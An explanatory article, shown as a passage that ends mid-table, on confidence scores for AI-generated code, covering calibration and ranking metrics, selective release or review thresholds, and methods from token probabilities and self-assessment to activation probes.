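# Confidence scores for AI-generated code: how well they flag errors before deployment

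## Why generated code needs a confidence score

A confidence score for generated code is a number that estimates how likely a program written by a language model is to be correct. People use it to decide whether to deploy the program directly or have someone review it first. The field that produces these scores, uncertainty quantification, developed around classifiers and later around models that answer questions in prose. Researchers have only recently applied it to code, and some results so far conflict.

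Language models already write a lot of code. The *State of Code Developer Survey 2027* by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, puts their share of committed code (code saved to a project's shared history) at 65%. Some AI companies report higher shares for their own code. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, subject to approval by its engineers, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Anthropic's model Claude writes 90% of the company's code, according to Europa Press's *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026).

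### How a model writes a program

A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens. In code, a token may be a whole word such as `return`, part of a variable name, a bracket or a run of spaces. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and the text so far. A decoding procedure then picks one token and adds it to the text. These steps repeat until the procedure picks a token that marks the end of the answer, and none of them runs the program.

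The function below is a plausible answer to a small coding task. It should take a list of numbers and a threshold, and return `True` if any two of the numbers are closer together than the threshold.

```python
def has_close_pair(numbers, threshold):
    for i in range(len(numbers) - 1):
        if abs(numbers[i] - numbers[i + 1]) < threshold:
            return True
    return False
```

The function reads well. Its loop correctly stops one short of the end of the list, and on `[1.0, 1.2, 5.0]` with a threshold of 0.5 it correctly returns `True`. But it compares only neighbours, so it returns `False` on `[1.0, 5.0, 1.2]`, where the two close numbers are not adjacent. Sorting the list first, with `numbers = sorted(numbers)`, would fix this because it puts the closest pair side by side. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) shows a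 real model making this mistake. Of two solutions to one task from CodeLlama, an open model for code, one compares every pair and passes the tests, while the other checks only adjacent elements and fails.

The sorted and unsorted versions first differ at the first token of the function's body. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to `for`, 0.3 to `numbers`, which would open the sorting line, and 0.1 to all other tokens combined. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it always starts with the loop, which can still lead to a correct program if a second loop inside it compares every pair. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so about three in ten runs would start by sorting. Each token becomes part of the input to every later step, so one different token can lead to a very different program. The same prompt can therefore produce a working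 program on one run and a faulty one on another.

A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. If the model's raw score for token $i$ is $z_i$, the probability of drawing that token at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}.$$

At $T=1$, the model's probabilities are unchanged. Lower values give more weight to the most likely token, and as $T$ approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Studies of confidence often use both greedy decoding and sampling at $T=1$. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) compared scoring methods across Python, Java and SQL (the language of database queries). For each task, they scored one program generated greedily and sampled ten more at temperature 1.0 to see how much those agreed with it.

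Multiplying the token probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_L$ gives the probability that the model writes exactly this program, not the probability that the program is correct. A function of 40 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has a product of about 0.13, yet it may be flawless. A correct program can have a low product because many other texts, with other variable names or another kind of loop, would do the same job. A faulty program can also have high token probabilities. The neighbour-only function consists of ordinary tokens in an ordinary order, and its fault is a missing line, which has no tokens to receive a low probability. The 0.6 on `for` is at most a faint hint of the problem. Rathnasuriya and Yang attribute the difficulty to a mismatch between probabilities, which belong to single tokens during generation, and correctness, which belongs to the finished program when it runs.

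### What counts as correct

A program is functionally correct if it does what the request asked on every valid input. For most programs, no finite number of runs can prove this, so researchers use a proxy. Bouchard and colleagues count a Python or Java program as correct if it passes all the unit tests for the problem. Each unit test pairs a fixed input with the output the program should produce. For SQL, they compare the generated query's output with that of a reference query.

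Base accuracy, usually reported as pass@1, is the share of a model's programs that are correct before any filtering. In a comparison of five models by Bouchard and colleagues, it ranged from 0.51 (GPT-4o-mini) to 0.91 (Gemini-2.5-Pro) on Python. It was close to 0.5 for every model on Java and between 0.21 and 0.45 on SQL. The task matters as much as the model. Rathnasuriya and Yang tested four open models with seven to eight billion parameters, and the best solved 78% of one set of short Python functions but only 24% of a set that relies heavily on software libraries.

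A model with a base accuracy of 0.91 on 1,055 Python problems writes about 95 incorrect programs, but the accuracy figure doesn't show which ones they are. A model may also get better at writing programs without its confidence becoming a better predictor of which ones fail.

The models in both studies are at least one generation old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes, but the number of wrong programs can still rise as companies generate more code. A company that receives 1,000 generated programs a month at 95% accuracy gets 50 wrong ones; if accuracy rises to 99% while volume grows to 10,000, it gets 100. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found that review was already the bottleneck at firms with coding agents, so people can't simply read everything more carefully. Some wrong programs crash at once and do little harm, but others, like the neighbour-only function,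 keep returning believable answers. Bouchard and colleagues see the greatest risk where code runs with little or no human review, as it does with autonomous coding agents and with text-to-SQL tools, which turn a plain-language question into a query and send it straight to a database.

Benchmarks supply the tasks and the means of checking them. The ones that matter most for confidence scores are these:

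| Benchmark | Language | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Python | Problems from the programming sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, over a range of difficulty |
| MBPP | Python | "Mostly Basic Python Problems", short introductory exercises; MBPP+ adds stronger tests |
| MultiPL-E | Java and others | Translations of Python benchmarks, among them 386 MBPP problems in Java |
| HumanEval | Python | 164 functions to write from a signature and a description; HumanEval+ adds stronger tests |
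| HumanEval-X | Python, Java, C++, JavaScript, Go | The HumanEval tasks, rewritten by hand for several languages |
| BigCodeBench | Python | 1,140 tasks that call functions from 139 software libraries |
| LiveSQLBench | SQL | Questions and database descriptions, from single-table look-ups to complex joins; 270 problems in the SQLite dialect |
| Spider | SQL | Questions in plain English about many databases from different subject areas |
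| BIRD | SQL | Questions about larger and untidier databases, often with a need for outside knowledge |

### When tests are missing or weak

Running a program against good tests is still the best check available, because it shows directly how the code behaves. Bouchard and colleagues say this too, although they propose an alternative. A single test with an unsorted list is enough to reveal the error in the neighbour-only function, however probable its tokens were.

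Such a test is hard to obtain when someone wants to use the code, because it requires an expected output. Benchmark problems come with one, but an analyst who asks a text-to-SQL tool for last quarter's revenue by region has nothing comparable to check the result against. The correct query would provide it, but an analyst who already had that query would not need the tool. Often the request is also too vague to have a single correct answer. For example, "revenue" may or may not include refunded orders, and no test can determine which meaning the analyst intended.

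The machine checking a generated program sometimes cannot run it. The program may depend on libraries or services that the machine lacks, or on a private database that the tool's makers have no permission to open. Running unknown code also requires a sandbox, an isolated environment in which a faulty program can do no damage. Without one, a query that wrongly deletes rows will delete them during the check. Even when the program can run, Rathnasuriya and Yang point out, preparing tests for every generated candidate can take too many resources. They also do not regard program analysis, which inspects code for defects, as a full substitute. It can find particular classes of defect, but it does not in general estimate whether an arbitrary program meets its specification.

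A model can also write the tests, but Bouchard and colleagues warn that these may cover too little and may follow the same patterns as the model's own solutions, so code that passes them may still be wrong. They don't measure how often this happens. In the example, a model that has taken "any two numbers" to mean "any two neighbours" is likely to write its tests under the same misreading. If the tests contain only sorted lists, the faulty function passes them all. If they include `[1.0, 5.0, 1.2]`, the model may well give `False` as the expected output, in which case the faulty function passes and the correct one fails.

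Tests written by people have gaps as well, which is why HumanEval and MBPP now have versions with stronger suites. Because a study uses tests to decide which programs are correct, these gaps make any measurement of a confidence score less reliable. If every list in the example's test suite were sorted, the study would label the neighbour-only function correct. It would then count a low confidence score for that function as a mistake, even though the function is wrong. Similarly, a SQL query that fails to exclude cancelled orders returns the same result as the reference query on any database that contains no cancelled orders. This alone is reason to be somewhat suspicious of a very small difference between two scoring methods.

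### Release, review or refuse

When tests are unavailable, something else must inform the decision about whether to use a program. Rathnasuriya and Yang formalize this decision. A model receives a prompt $x$ and produces a program $y$, which would either pass or fail the right tests. A score $S(x,y)$ replaces the unknown result, and a rule uses the score to decide whether to accept the program or abstain. Bouchard and colleagues add that the score should lie between 0 and 1 and that computing it should require neither tests nor running the program.

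Abstaining can mean withholding the program or passing it on for further checks. Separating the two is useful in deployment because they burden different people in different ways. The possible outcomes are then release, human review and refusal. On release, the code enters the project, or the query runs and its result reaches the user, without anyone checking it first. In human review, a person reads the program before it is used and can test it on an awkward input. On refusal, nobody receives the program, and the system may report that it has no reliable answer, ask the user to restate the request or hand the task to a stronger model.

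The simplest rule needs two thresholds. For example, a team might release code that scores 0.9 or more, refuse code that scores below 0.4 and review the rest. If the neighbour-only function scores 0.95, the team releases it, and the error may show up when the function receives an unsorted list or may never be noticed. At 0.7, an engineer reviews the function and may or may not think of unsorted lists. At 0.2, the team rightly refuses it, but would also refuse a correct version with the same score. Where no reviewer is available, as when a user is waiting for a database answer in a chat window, a single threshold separates release from refusal.

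The right thresholds depend on how bad a silent error is compared with an hour of review or a lost answer, which a team can debate without knowing anything about language models. But thresholds help only if the score ranks correct programs above incorrect ones. AUROC measures how well it does this. For the score to be read as a probability, it must also be calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten programs that score 0.9 are correct.

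## Ranking, calibration and the error rate of accepted code

Studies of confidence scores report several measures, and a score can do well on any one of them and badly on the others. Discrimination is how well a score ranks correct programs above incorrect ones. Calibration is how closely the scores match how often programs turn out to be correct. Selective performance is how many programs a team can accept and how many of those are wrong.

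To distinguish ranking, calibration and the error rate of accepted code, suppose a model has written 200 programs. The confidence score is 0.9 for 100 programs, of which 60 are correct, and 0.3 for the other 100, of which 30 are correct. Base accuracy is therefore 90 out of 200, or 45%.

### Discrimination

AUROC is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of correct programs that pass a threshold against the share of wrong programs that pass it, as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The area under this curve equals a probability that is easier to picture. Draw one correct and one wrong program at random. AUROC is the chance that the correct one has the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

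$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(S_{\text{correct}} > S_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(S_{\text{correct}} = S_{\text{wrong}}).$$

In the example, 90 correct and 110 wrong programs form 9,900 pairs. The correct program has the higher score in 60 × 70 = 4,200 of them, the two tie in 4,500, and the wrong program has the higher score in 1,200. AUROC counts each tie as half, so it is (4,200 + 2,250) / 9,900, or about 0.65.

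AUROC is calculated from pairs of one correct and one wrong program, so it doesn't depend on base accuracy, the share of all programs that are correct. This makes it convenient for comparing confidence scores across models of different strength, but a team deciding what to release also needs to know the base accuracy.

### Calibration

*Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) measured the calibration of confidence scores for generated code in two ways.

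Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts programs into bins by score, usually ten bins of equal width. For each bin $b$ it takes the gap between the share of correct programs and the average score, then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of programs $n_b$:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{average score}_b\bigr|.$$

The programs with a score of 0.9 are correct 60% of the time, a gap of 0.3. Those with a score of 0.3 are correct 30% of the time, so they have no gap. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.15.

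The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between each score $s_i$ and the outcome $z_i$, which is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i - z_i)^2.$$

Lower is better, and the example gives 0.27. That number means little until one knows what a lazy forecaster would get. Always predicting the base accuracy $a$ gives a Brier score of $a(1-a)$, here 0.2475. The Brier skill score measures the improvement over this constant prediction:

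$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{B}{a(1-a)}.$$

A perfect score has a skill of 1 and the constant has 0. The example has about −0.09, which is slightly worse than ignoring the individual programs. Small positive values can be good. Spiess and colleagues note that the German weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast. Their best result was 0.15, with the older model GPT-3.5 completing single lines of code.

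A constant score can be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which programs need a reviewer. Suppose all 200 programs get a score of 0.45, and 45% of them are correct. They share one bin, where the score equals the fraction correct, so ECE is zero. But every pair is tied, so AUROC is 0.5, and any threshold accepts either all the programs or none.

A score can also rank programs perfectly but be poorly calibrated. If it is 0.02 for every correct program and 0.01 for every wrong one, AUROC is 1.0, and a threshold between the two values separates the programs without error. As a probability of correctness, though, 0.02 is far too low for programs that are all correct.

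Rescaling can repair the numbers. In the 200-program example, replace every 0.9 with 0.6 and leave 0.3 alone. ECE falls from 0.15 to zero, and skill rises from −0.09 to +0.09. AUROC stays at 0.65, because no program has overtaken another. The same holds for any strictly increasing change of scale, such as squaring a score between 0 and 1. (A change that merges different values creates ties, which can move AUROC a little.)

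In practice, researchers fit the new scale to programs whose correctness they already know. A common method, Platt scaling, fits two numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha\,\ell + \beta)}}, \qquad \ell = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

When $\alpha$ is positive, the programs keep their order. If the original score is almost unrelated to correctness, the fitted $\alpha$ is near zero and every program receives a confidence score close to the base accuracy. Spiess and colleagues call this "bucket collapse" and warn that it produces a deceptively low ECE.

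Rathnasuriya and Yang found much the same with average token probability. Platt scaling cut the Brier score for CodeLlama's programs from 0.459 to 0.248 on MBPP+ and from 0.856 to 0.061 on BigCodeBench, but the skill afterwards was only about 0.001 on both. The final Brier score is about four times lower on BigCodeBench only because CodeLlama solves so few of its tasks that "probably wrong" is nearly always a good forecast.

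A scale fitted on one kind of task can also fail on another. Spiess and colleagues fitted a scale on line completion, where about a third of the outputs passed their tests, and applied it to writing whole functions. Average skill fell from 0.12 to −1.28. A scale fitted for a different confidence score transferred well between two sets of function-writing tasks with similar base accuracy, with skill falling only from 0.14 to 0.12.

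Spiess and colleagues argue that calibration, unlike a good ranking alone, lets a team match its effort to the risk, with a quick look at one program and a careful review of another. If a score is calibrated at every value, the expected error rate among accepted programs is the average of $1 - s$ over them. This rate can still be high. After the repair, the 0.6 group in the example has an accurate score, but 40% of its programs are wrong.

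### Coverage and selective error

Accepting only the higher-scoring group in the example gives a coverage of 50% and a selective error of 40%. Accepting everything raises coverage to 100% and selective error to 55%. A finer score allows many thresholds, and plotting selective error against coverage at each one gives the risk-coverage curve. Recalibration does not change this curve or AUROC, because both use the scores only to order the programs, but the curve also depends heavily on base accuracy.

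The idea of letting a machine decline to answer goes back to the 1950s. C. K. Chow's 1957 paper on character recognition described a system that could reject a character instead of identifying it. Its decision rule minimised the expected loss from the system's decisions or, alternatively, the error rate for a given rejection rate. Chow's 1970 paper studied the trade-off between errors and rejections. Chow's rule, as it is now known, rejects an input when the probability of its most likely class is too low. If those probabilities are exactly right, no other rule rejects fewer inputs at the same error rate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that this guarantee can fail when the probabilities are estimated, as they always are for generated code.

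El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the term "selective classification" and described the trade-off between coverage and risk. They showed that a classifier can reach zero error and still answer some of the time if the labels contain no noise and the correct rule is one of a finite list of candidates. It answers only when all the candidates that fit the training data agree, and the share of inputs it rejects shrinks as the training data grow. This guarantee does not hold in general for an infinite list. For some distributions of inputs, a linear classifier that must never err has to reject everything. Requiring very few errors may therefore leave very little coverage.

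In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) applied the approach to modern networks. Their method requires only that the confidence score rank inputs, and it picks a threshold that keeps the error below a chosen limit with high probability. One of their networks mislabelled about 6.5% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. With the limit set at 1%, the network labelled 79% of the test images and got 0.9% of those wrong. With the limit at 5%, it labelled 96%.

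One of two common ways to state the goal is to set a limit on selective error and then maximise coverage. The other is to assign a penalty to each error and each rejection. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) shows that both formulations lead to the same kind of optimal strategy. Geifman and El-Yaniv preferred the limit because it is often hard to choose a meaningful penalty, for instance for switching off an autopilot.

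A low selective error can come from an accurate model rather than a good score. If 99% of a model's programs are correct and the scores are random numbers, accepting the top-scoring half leaves about 1% errors, the same as accepting everything. Rathnasuriya and Yang's experiments on MBPP+ include a milder case. Keeping the tenth of CodeLlama's programs with the highest average token probability cut the error rate from 54% to 34%. For OpenCoder, a stronger model, the same filter left the error rate unchanged at 29%, and the score's AUROC was 0.51. OpenCoder's accepted programs still had a lower error rate than CodeLlama's because OpenCoder made fewer errors before filtering.

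### One AUROC at two base accuracies

A team that reads of an AUROC of 0.85 may want to know what to expect from 1,000 generated programs. AUROC alone doesn't determine the answer, so the calculation needs an assumption about how the scores are distributed. A common one is that the scores of correct programs and the scores of wrong programs each follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with the same spread. If the two averages lie $d$ standard deviations apart, then

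$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below $x$. An AUROC of 0.85 corresponds to a separation of about 1.47.

Suppose the team sets the threshold so that 10% of wrong programs pass. The threshold then lies 1.28 standard deviations above the average wrong program and just under 0.2 below the average correct one. About 57% of correct programs pass. These two pass rates are the same whatever the base accuracy, but the numbers of programs behind them are not:

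| | 90% base accuracy | 50% base accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 900 | 500 |
| Wrong programs | 100 | 500 |
| Correct programs accepted | 516 | 287 |
| Wrong programs accepted | 10 | 50 |
| Coverage | 53% | 34% |
| Selective error | 2% | 15% |

In general, if a share $c$ of correct programs and a share $f$ of wrong programs pass, and base accuracy is $a$, then

$$\text{coverage} = ac + (1-a)f, \qquad \text{selective error} = \frac{(1-a)f}{ac + (1-a)f}.$$

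The same score and threshold can therefore let through about one wrong program in every 50 accepted, or about one in seven, depending on base accuracy. AUROC alone is not enough to judge whether a filter is safe. At 90% base accuracy, the filter also holds back 384 correct programs to stop 90 wrong ones.

The team with the weaker model could bring its selective error down to 2% by raising its threshold, but under the same assumptions it would then accept only about 29 of the 1,000 programs. At that point, improving the model would help far more than adjusting the threshold.

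Models with base accuracies this far apart can have nearly equal AUROCs. On Python problems, Bouchard and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.857 for functional entropy with Gemini-2.5-Flash, which solved 87% of the problems, and 0.859 with GPT-4o-mini, which solved 51%. If the scores were normally distributed and the threshold accepted one in ten of the wrong programs, about 2.5% of the accepted programs would be wrong for the first model and about 14% for the second.

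### The top of the ranking

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a team uses only one to decide which code to release, and a reviewer may still catch errors in code that scores below it. The order of two programs that would both go to review does not affect what the team releases, yet it counts as much towards AUROC as the order of two programs with top scores.

Two scores can have the same AUROC and still differ where it matters. Here are two rankings of ten programs, from highest score to lowest, with C for correct and W for wrong:

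- Ranking A: `C C C W W C W C W W`
- Ranking B: `W C C C C C W W W W`

In both rankings, the correct program comes first in 20 of the 25 pairs, so AUROC is 0.80. A team that releases the top three programs gets no errors from ranking A and one from ranking B. A team that releases the top six gets two errors from A and one from B. The better score therefore depends on how many programs the team plans to release.

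A few wrong programs with very high confidence scores can sharply raise the error rate of the code a strict filter accepts. In the earlier example of 1,000 programs at 50% base accuracy, the strict threshold accepts about 29 programs at a 2% error rate. If ten of the 500 wrong programs moved to the very top of the ranking, AUROC would fall only from 0.85 to about 0.83, but the same threshold would accept about 39 programs, and about 27% of them would be wrong. The earlier calculation used normal curves, which rule out such a cluster of confident mistakes, so its figures for very strict thresholds are probably too optimistic for real code.

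ECE can also miss the problem because it weights each bin by its size. If 2% of programs have a score of 0.95 and only 70% of those are correct, the programs a team trusts most have an error rate of 30% instead of the 5% their score implies, but this adds only 0.005 to ECE.

Rathnasuriya and Yang found an extreme case on BigCodeBench, where they kept only the 10% of each model's programs with the highest average token probability (114 of 1,140). None of the programs kept from CodeLlama or QwenCoder passed its tests. A random 10% would have contained about seven passing programs from CodeLlama and nine from QwenCoder, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But both models solved fewer than 10% of the tasks, and the same filter modestly improved accuracy for the study's two stronger models.

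A team can measure selective error directly, at the coverage it intends to use and on programs like the ones it will generate. This takes many labelled programs, because a strict threshold accepts few of them. The highest-confidence tenth of MBPP+ is 38 programs, so one more failure raises the measured error rate by 2.6 percentage points.

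## Confidence read from a single answer

The confidence scores that require the least compute need only one generated program. Some come from the token probabilities the model computed while writing it. Others come from asking the model whether the program is correct, or from a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input.

### Token probabilities

Bouchard and colleagues compared five ways of turning token probabilities into a score. Suppose a program has $L$ tokens and the model gave the $j$-th one a probability of $p_j$. The length-normalised sequence probability is the geometric mean:

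$$\mathrm{LNSP} = \Bigl(\prod_{j=1}^{L} p_j\Bigr)^{1/L}.$$

Taking the root keeps long programs from scoring low just because they have more tokens. The minimum token probability is the lowest $p_j$ in the program.

The other three scores also use the tokens that the model could have written instead. The probability margin is the average lead of the most likely token over the second most likely:

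$$\mathrm{PM} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\,(p_{j,1} - p_{j,2}).$$

Negentropy measures how strongly the probability concentrates on one token. It takes the $K$ most likely tokens at a position and rescales their probabilities to values $q_{j,1}, \dots, q_{j,K}$ that add up to 1. Then

$$N_j = 1 + \frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_{j,k}\ln q_{j,k}.$$

$N_j$ is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if all $K$ tokens are equally likely. The average token negentropy is the mean of $N_j$ over the program, and the minimum token negentropy is the lowest $N_j$ in the program.

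Take again the function that should report whether any two numbers are closer together than a threshold. Suppose a model correctly compares every pair but then writes `if gap <= threshold:`, where `gap` is the distance between the two numbers. "Closer than" requires `<`, so the function gives a wrong answer when two numbers are exactly the threshold apart. To keep the arithmetic short, treat the line as five tokens, with only two candidates at each position ($K=2$):

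| Token | Probability | Second candidate | Margin | Negentropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `if` | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| `gap` | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| `<=` | 0.55 | 0.45 (`<`) | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| `threshold` | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| `:` | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.86 |

The next table gives the scores for this line alone and for a 100-token program that contains it, where the other 95 tokens also have a probability of 0.98. The last column gives the scores for a correct 100-token program in which each token has a probability of 0.97.

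| Score | Faulty line | Faulty program | Correct program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised sequence probability | 0.87 | 0.974 | 0.970 |
| Probability margin | 0.79 | 0.951 | 0.940 |
| Average token negentropy | 0.69 | 0.850 | 0.806 |
| Minimum token probability | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| Minimum token negentropy | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

All three averages rank the faulty program above the correct one, because 99 high-probability tokens outweigh one with a probability near 0.5. Both minimums rank the correct program higher.

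Two answers can have the same minimum token probability but different minimum negentropy. A chosen token at 0.55 may have one alternative at 0.45 or four at about 0.11 each. The minimum token probability is 0.55 in both cases, but with $K=5$ the negentropy is 0.57 in the first and 0.18 in the second.

A minimum can also be low because of choices that do not matter. If the model had split its probability between `gap` and `distance` as a variable name, a correct program would have received the same low score. The minimum also does not help much with the earlier function that compares only neighbours, because its opening `for`, which had a probability of 0.6, is also the first token of a correct program with two nested loops.

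In Bouchard and colleagues' comparison, minimum token negentropy had the highest AUROC of the five scores in 12 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Its lead over the length-normalised sequence probability was large for Gemini-2.5-Pro on Python (0.77 versus 0.58) but small for GPT-4o-mini (0.78 versus 0.76).

Earlier work mostly used the average or product of token probabilities. Spiess and colleagues tested both in 2024 on GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2, and found poor calibration before any rescaling. Among thousands of single-line completions with an average token probability above 90%, only 52% passed the tests. GPT-3.5 solved 72% of the MBPP tasks, but the product was usually close to zero, which gave an expected calibration error of 0.71. Codex was well calibrated for single tokens, which its training rewards, but not for whether whole lines passed the tests. The geometric mean gave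 small but consistent improvements.

### Asking the model about its own program

P(True) takes a second pass through the model. The prompt now contains the task $x$, the generated program $y$ and a question about whether the program is correct. The score is the probability that the model assigns to "True" as its next token:

$$P(\text{True}) = p(\text{"True"} \mid x, y).$$

A model may give some probability to outputs other than "True" and "False", such as a line break. Spiess and colleagues therefore also tested a normalised version, which divides the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". If "True" has 0.6 and "False" has 0.2, the normalised score is 0.75.

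Verbalised confidence needs no token probabilities, because the model writes its confidence as text. Bouchard and colleagues offered six options, from "No chance" (0%) to "Almost certain" (100%). With so few options, many programs get the same score, which leaves a team little room to adjust its threshold.

P(True) did better than verbalised confidence in 11 of Bouchard and colleagues' 15 combinations, but its AUROC varied widely, from 0.53, barely above guessing, to 0.83. The AUROC of verbalised confidence ranged from 0.54 to 0.80.

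Verbalised confidence did worse still in Spiess and colleagues' 2024 experiments, where its skill score never exceeded 0.02, even after Platt scaling. Normalised P(True) did better with GPT-3.5, scoring 0.14 on HumanEval and 0.11 on MBPP, but hardly helped with Codex. For line completion, its skill score was zero until the researchers added five earlier completions to the prompt, each marked as correct or incorrect. Random examples made no difference after rescaling, but examples similar to the new task raised the score to 0.08, and to 0.15 with rescaling. The method therefore depends on having similar code with known results.

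Stated confidence is still unreliable in newer models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 frontier models for their confidence in answers that were not specifically about code. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several had worse Brier scores than a calibrated random baseline. Small models can be worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that models with three to nine billion parameters gave near-maximum ratings more than 90% of the time, whether or not their answers were right. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) found that three models consistently overestimated how likely their code was to be secure, at all six temperatures tested.

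Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, asked two open models for a one-word verdict on their own programs. On one set of BigCodeBench tasks, Qwen3-Coder-30B approved 72% of its programs, but only 40% passed the tests. On LiveCodeBench, gpt-oss-20b was too strict, approving 45% of its programs when 80% passed. The probability of "Yes" was still useful for ranking programs, with an AUROC of 0.82 for Qwen3-Coder and 0.72 for gpt-oss on LiveCodeBench, and about 0.65 for both on BigCodeBench. Letting gpt-oss reason first raised its AUROC from 0.68 to 0.73 on a sample of 498 programs, but typically used 1,100 extra tokens per program.

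### Probes on hidden activations

For every token it reads or writes, a language model computes a long list of numbers at each of its layers. These are its hidden activations, also called hidden states. A probe is a small classifier that takes one such list, $h$, and returns a score. The usual choice is logistic regression:

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}}.$$

Researchers collect activations for programs whose test results they know, then fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to predict those results. They do not change the language model. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes a more elaborate design that reads the activations of all the code tokens in order, partly to try to locate the faulty line.

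Ribeiro, Devanbu and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, used a related method. For each task, they subtracted the activations for a wrong program from those for a correct one, then found the main direction in which these differences vary. A new program's score is its position along that direction. One task was to sum the odd numbers at even positions in a list. CodeLlama gave a higher probability to a solution that steps through the odd positions than to a correct one, but the activation score ranked the correct one higher. Across four open models, this score was better at picking out correct programs than token likelihood or stated confidence.

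The method was still far from reliable. When the task was to pick the correct program out of four, the best accuracy ranged from 41% to 63% across models and benchmarks, compared with 25% for guessing. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, then tried 576 configurations of the method and found no single best one. They suspected that the direction reflected incidental differences, such as variable names, so they also built pairs of programs that differed only in the fault, but this did not improve the results.

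Much of a probe's signal may come from the task rather than the program. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, applied a probe to the activations of a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any code. On 444 LiveCodeBench tasks, the probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.88 whether the program would pass. Prompt length alone gave 0.66, and the probe still reached 0.84 after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length.

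Campos and colleagues found the same with Qwen3-Coder. A probe given only the task reached an AUROC of 0.89, as good as one also given the program. With gpt-oss, adding the program raised AUROC from 0.72 to 0.85. They then compared only programs written for the same task, so that differences in task difficulty could not help. When they trained on one programming language and tested on another, AUROC within a task was 0.58 to 0.64 for every method, compared with an ordinary AUROC of 0.67 to 0.81. A team with one program per task can still use such a score, since a task's difficulty is a good reason to review the result, but the score is much less useful for choosing between two solutions to the same task.

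Probes also become less accurate on programs unlike their training data. When the training and test programs were in the same language, Campos and colleagues' probes scored 0.88 for Qwen3-Coder and 0.86 for gpt-oss, compared with 0.76 and 0.70 for the probability of "Yes". In a new language, the probes fell to 0.79 and 0.69, while the probability of "Yes" barely changed. Probes could also do worse than the probability of "Yes" when the benchmark changed. A Qwen3-Coder probe trained on BigCodeBench scored 0.70 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 0.82 for the probability of "Yes". In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) studied six diffusion models, which write code by repeatedly revising a partly masked text. Their probes separated passing from failing programs but did not consistently outperform the models' own confidence.

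### Three signals designed for code

*Code Is More Than Text* (2026), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the University of Cambridge, argues that confidence methods developed for prose ignore three properties of code. It builds a confidence signal from each property.

The first property is token fragility, meaning that a single wrong operator can break a program, whereas readers can usually still understand a sentence with one wrong word. The matching signal is the average of the five highest token entropies in the program. A token's entropy is higher when the model spreads probability more widely over the vocabulary. Averaging five values is a compromise between averaging over the whole program and using only the highest value.

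A program's text is also an unreliable guide to its algorithm, since correct programs can look very different and similar ones can follow different algorithms. The researchers therefore had the model write ten plans of six to ten steps in plain language, without programming constructs, and measured how far the wording of the steps agreed. For the close-pair task, agreement would be low if some plans sorted the list first and others did not. The score is calculated per task, so every program written for the same prompt gets the same score. To check that plans carry the important information, the researchers gave Qwen3-14B plans derived from reference solutions to 100 MBPP problems. It solved 98% of them, compared with 54% of MBPP without plans.

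The last signal comes from running the code. The model writes ten tests for the task, a sandbox runs the program on them, and the score is the share of tests the program passes. The combined score converts each signal to a rank between 0 and 1, then weights the tests at 0.4, the plans at 0.4 and token entropy at 0.2. Only token entropy can be computed from a single answer. The other two signals need extra generation, and the tests also need a sandbox.

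The experiments covered five open models with four Python benchmarks: HumanEval, MBPP and two difficulty levels of APPS, a collection of programming problems. Averaged over all of them, the AUROCs were:

| Signal | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Entropy, averaged over all tokens | 0.563 |
| Entropy of the single most uncertain token | 0.583 |
| Entropy of the five most uncertain tokens | 0.655 |
| Agreement among plans | 0.674 |
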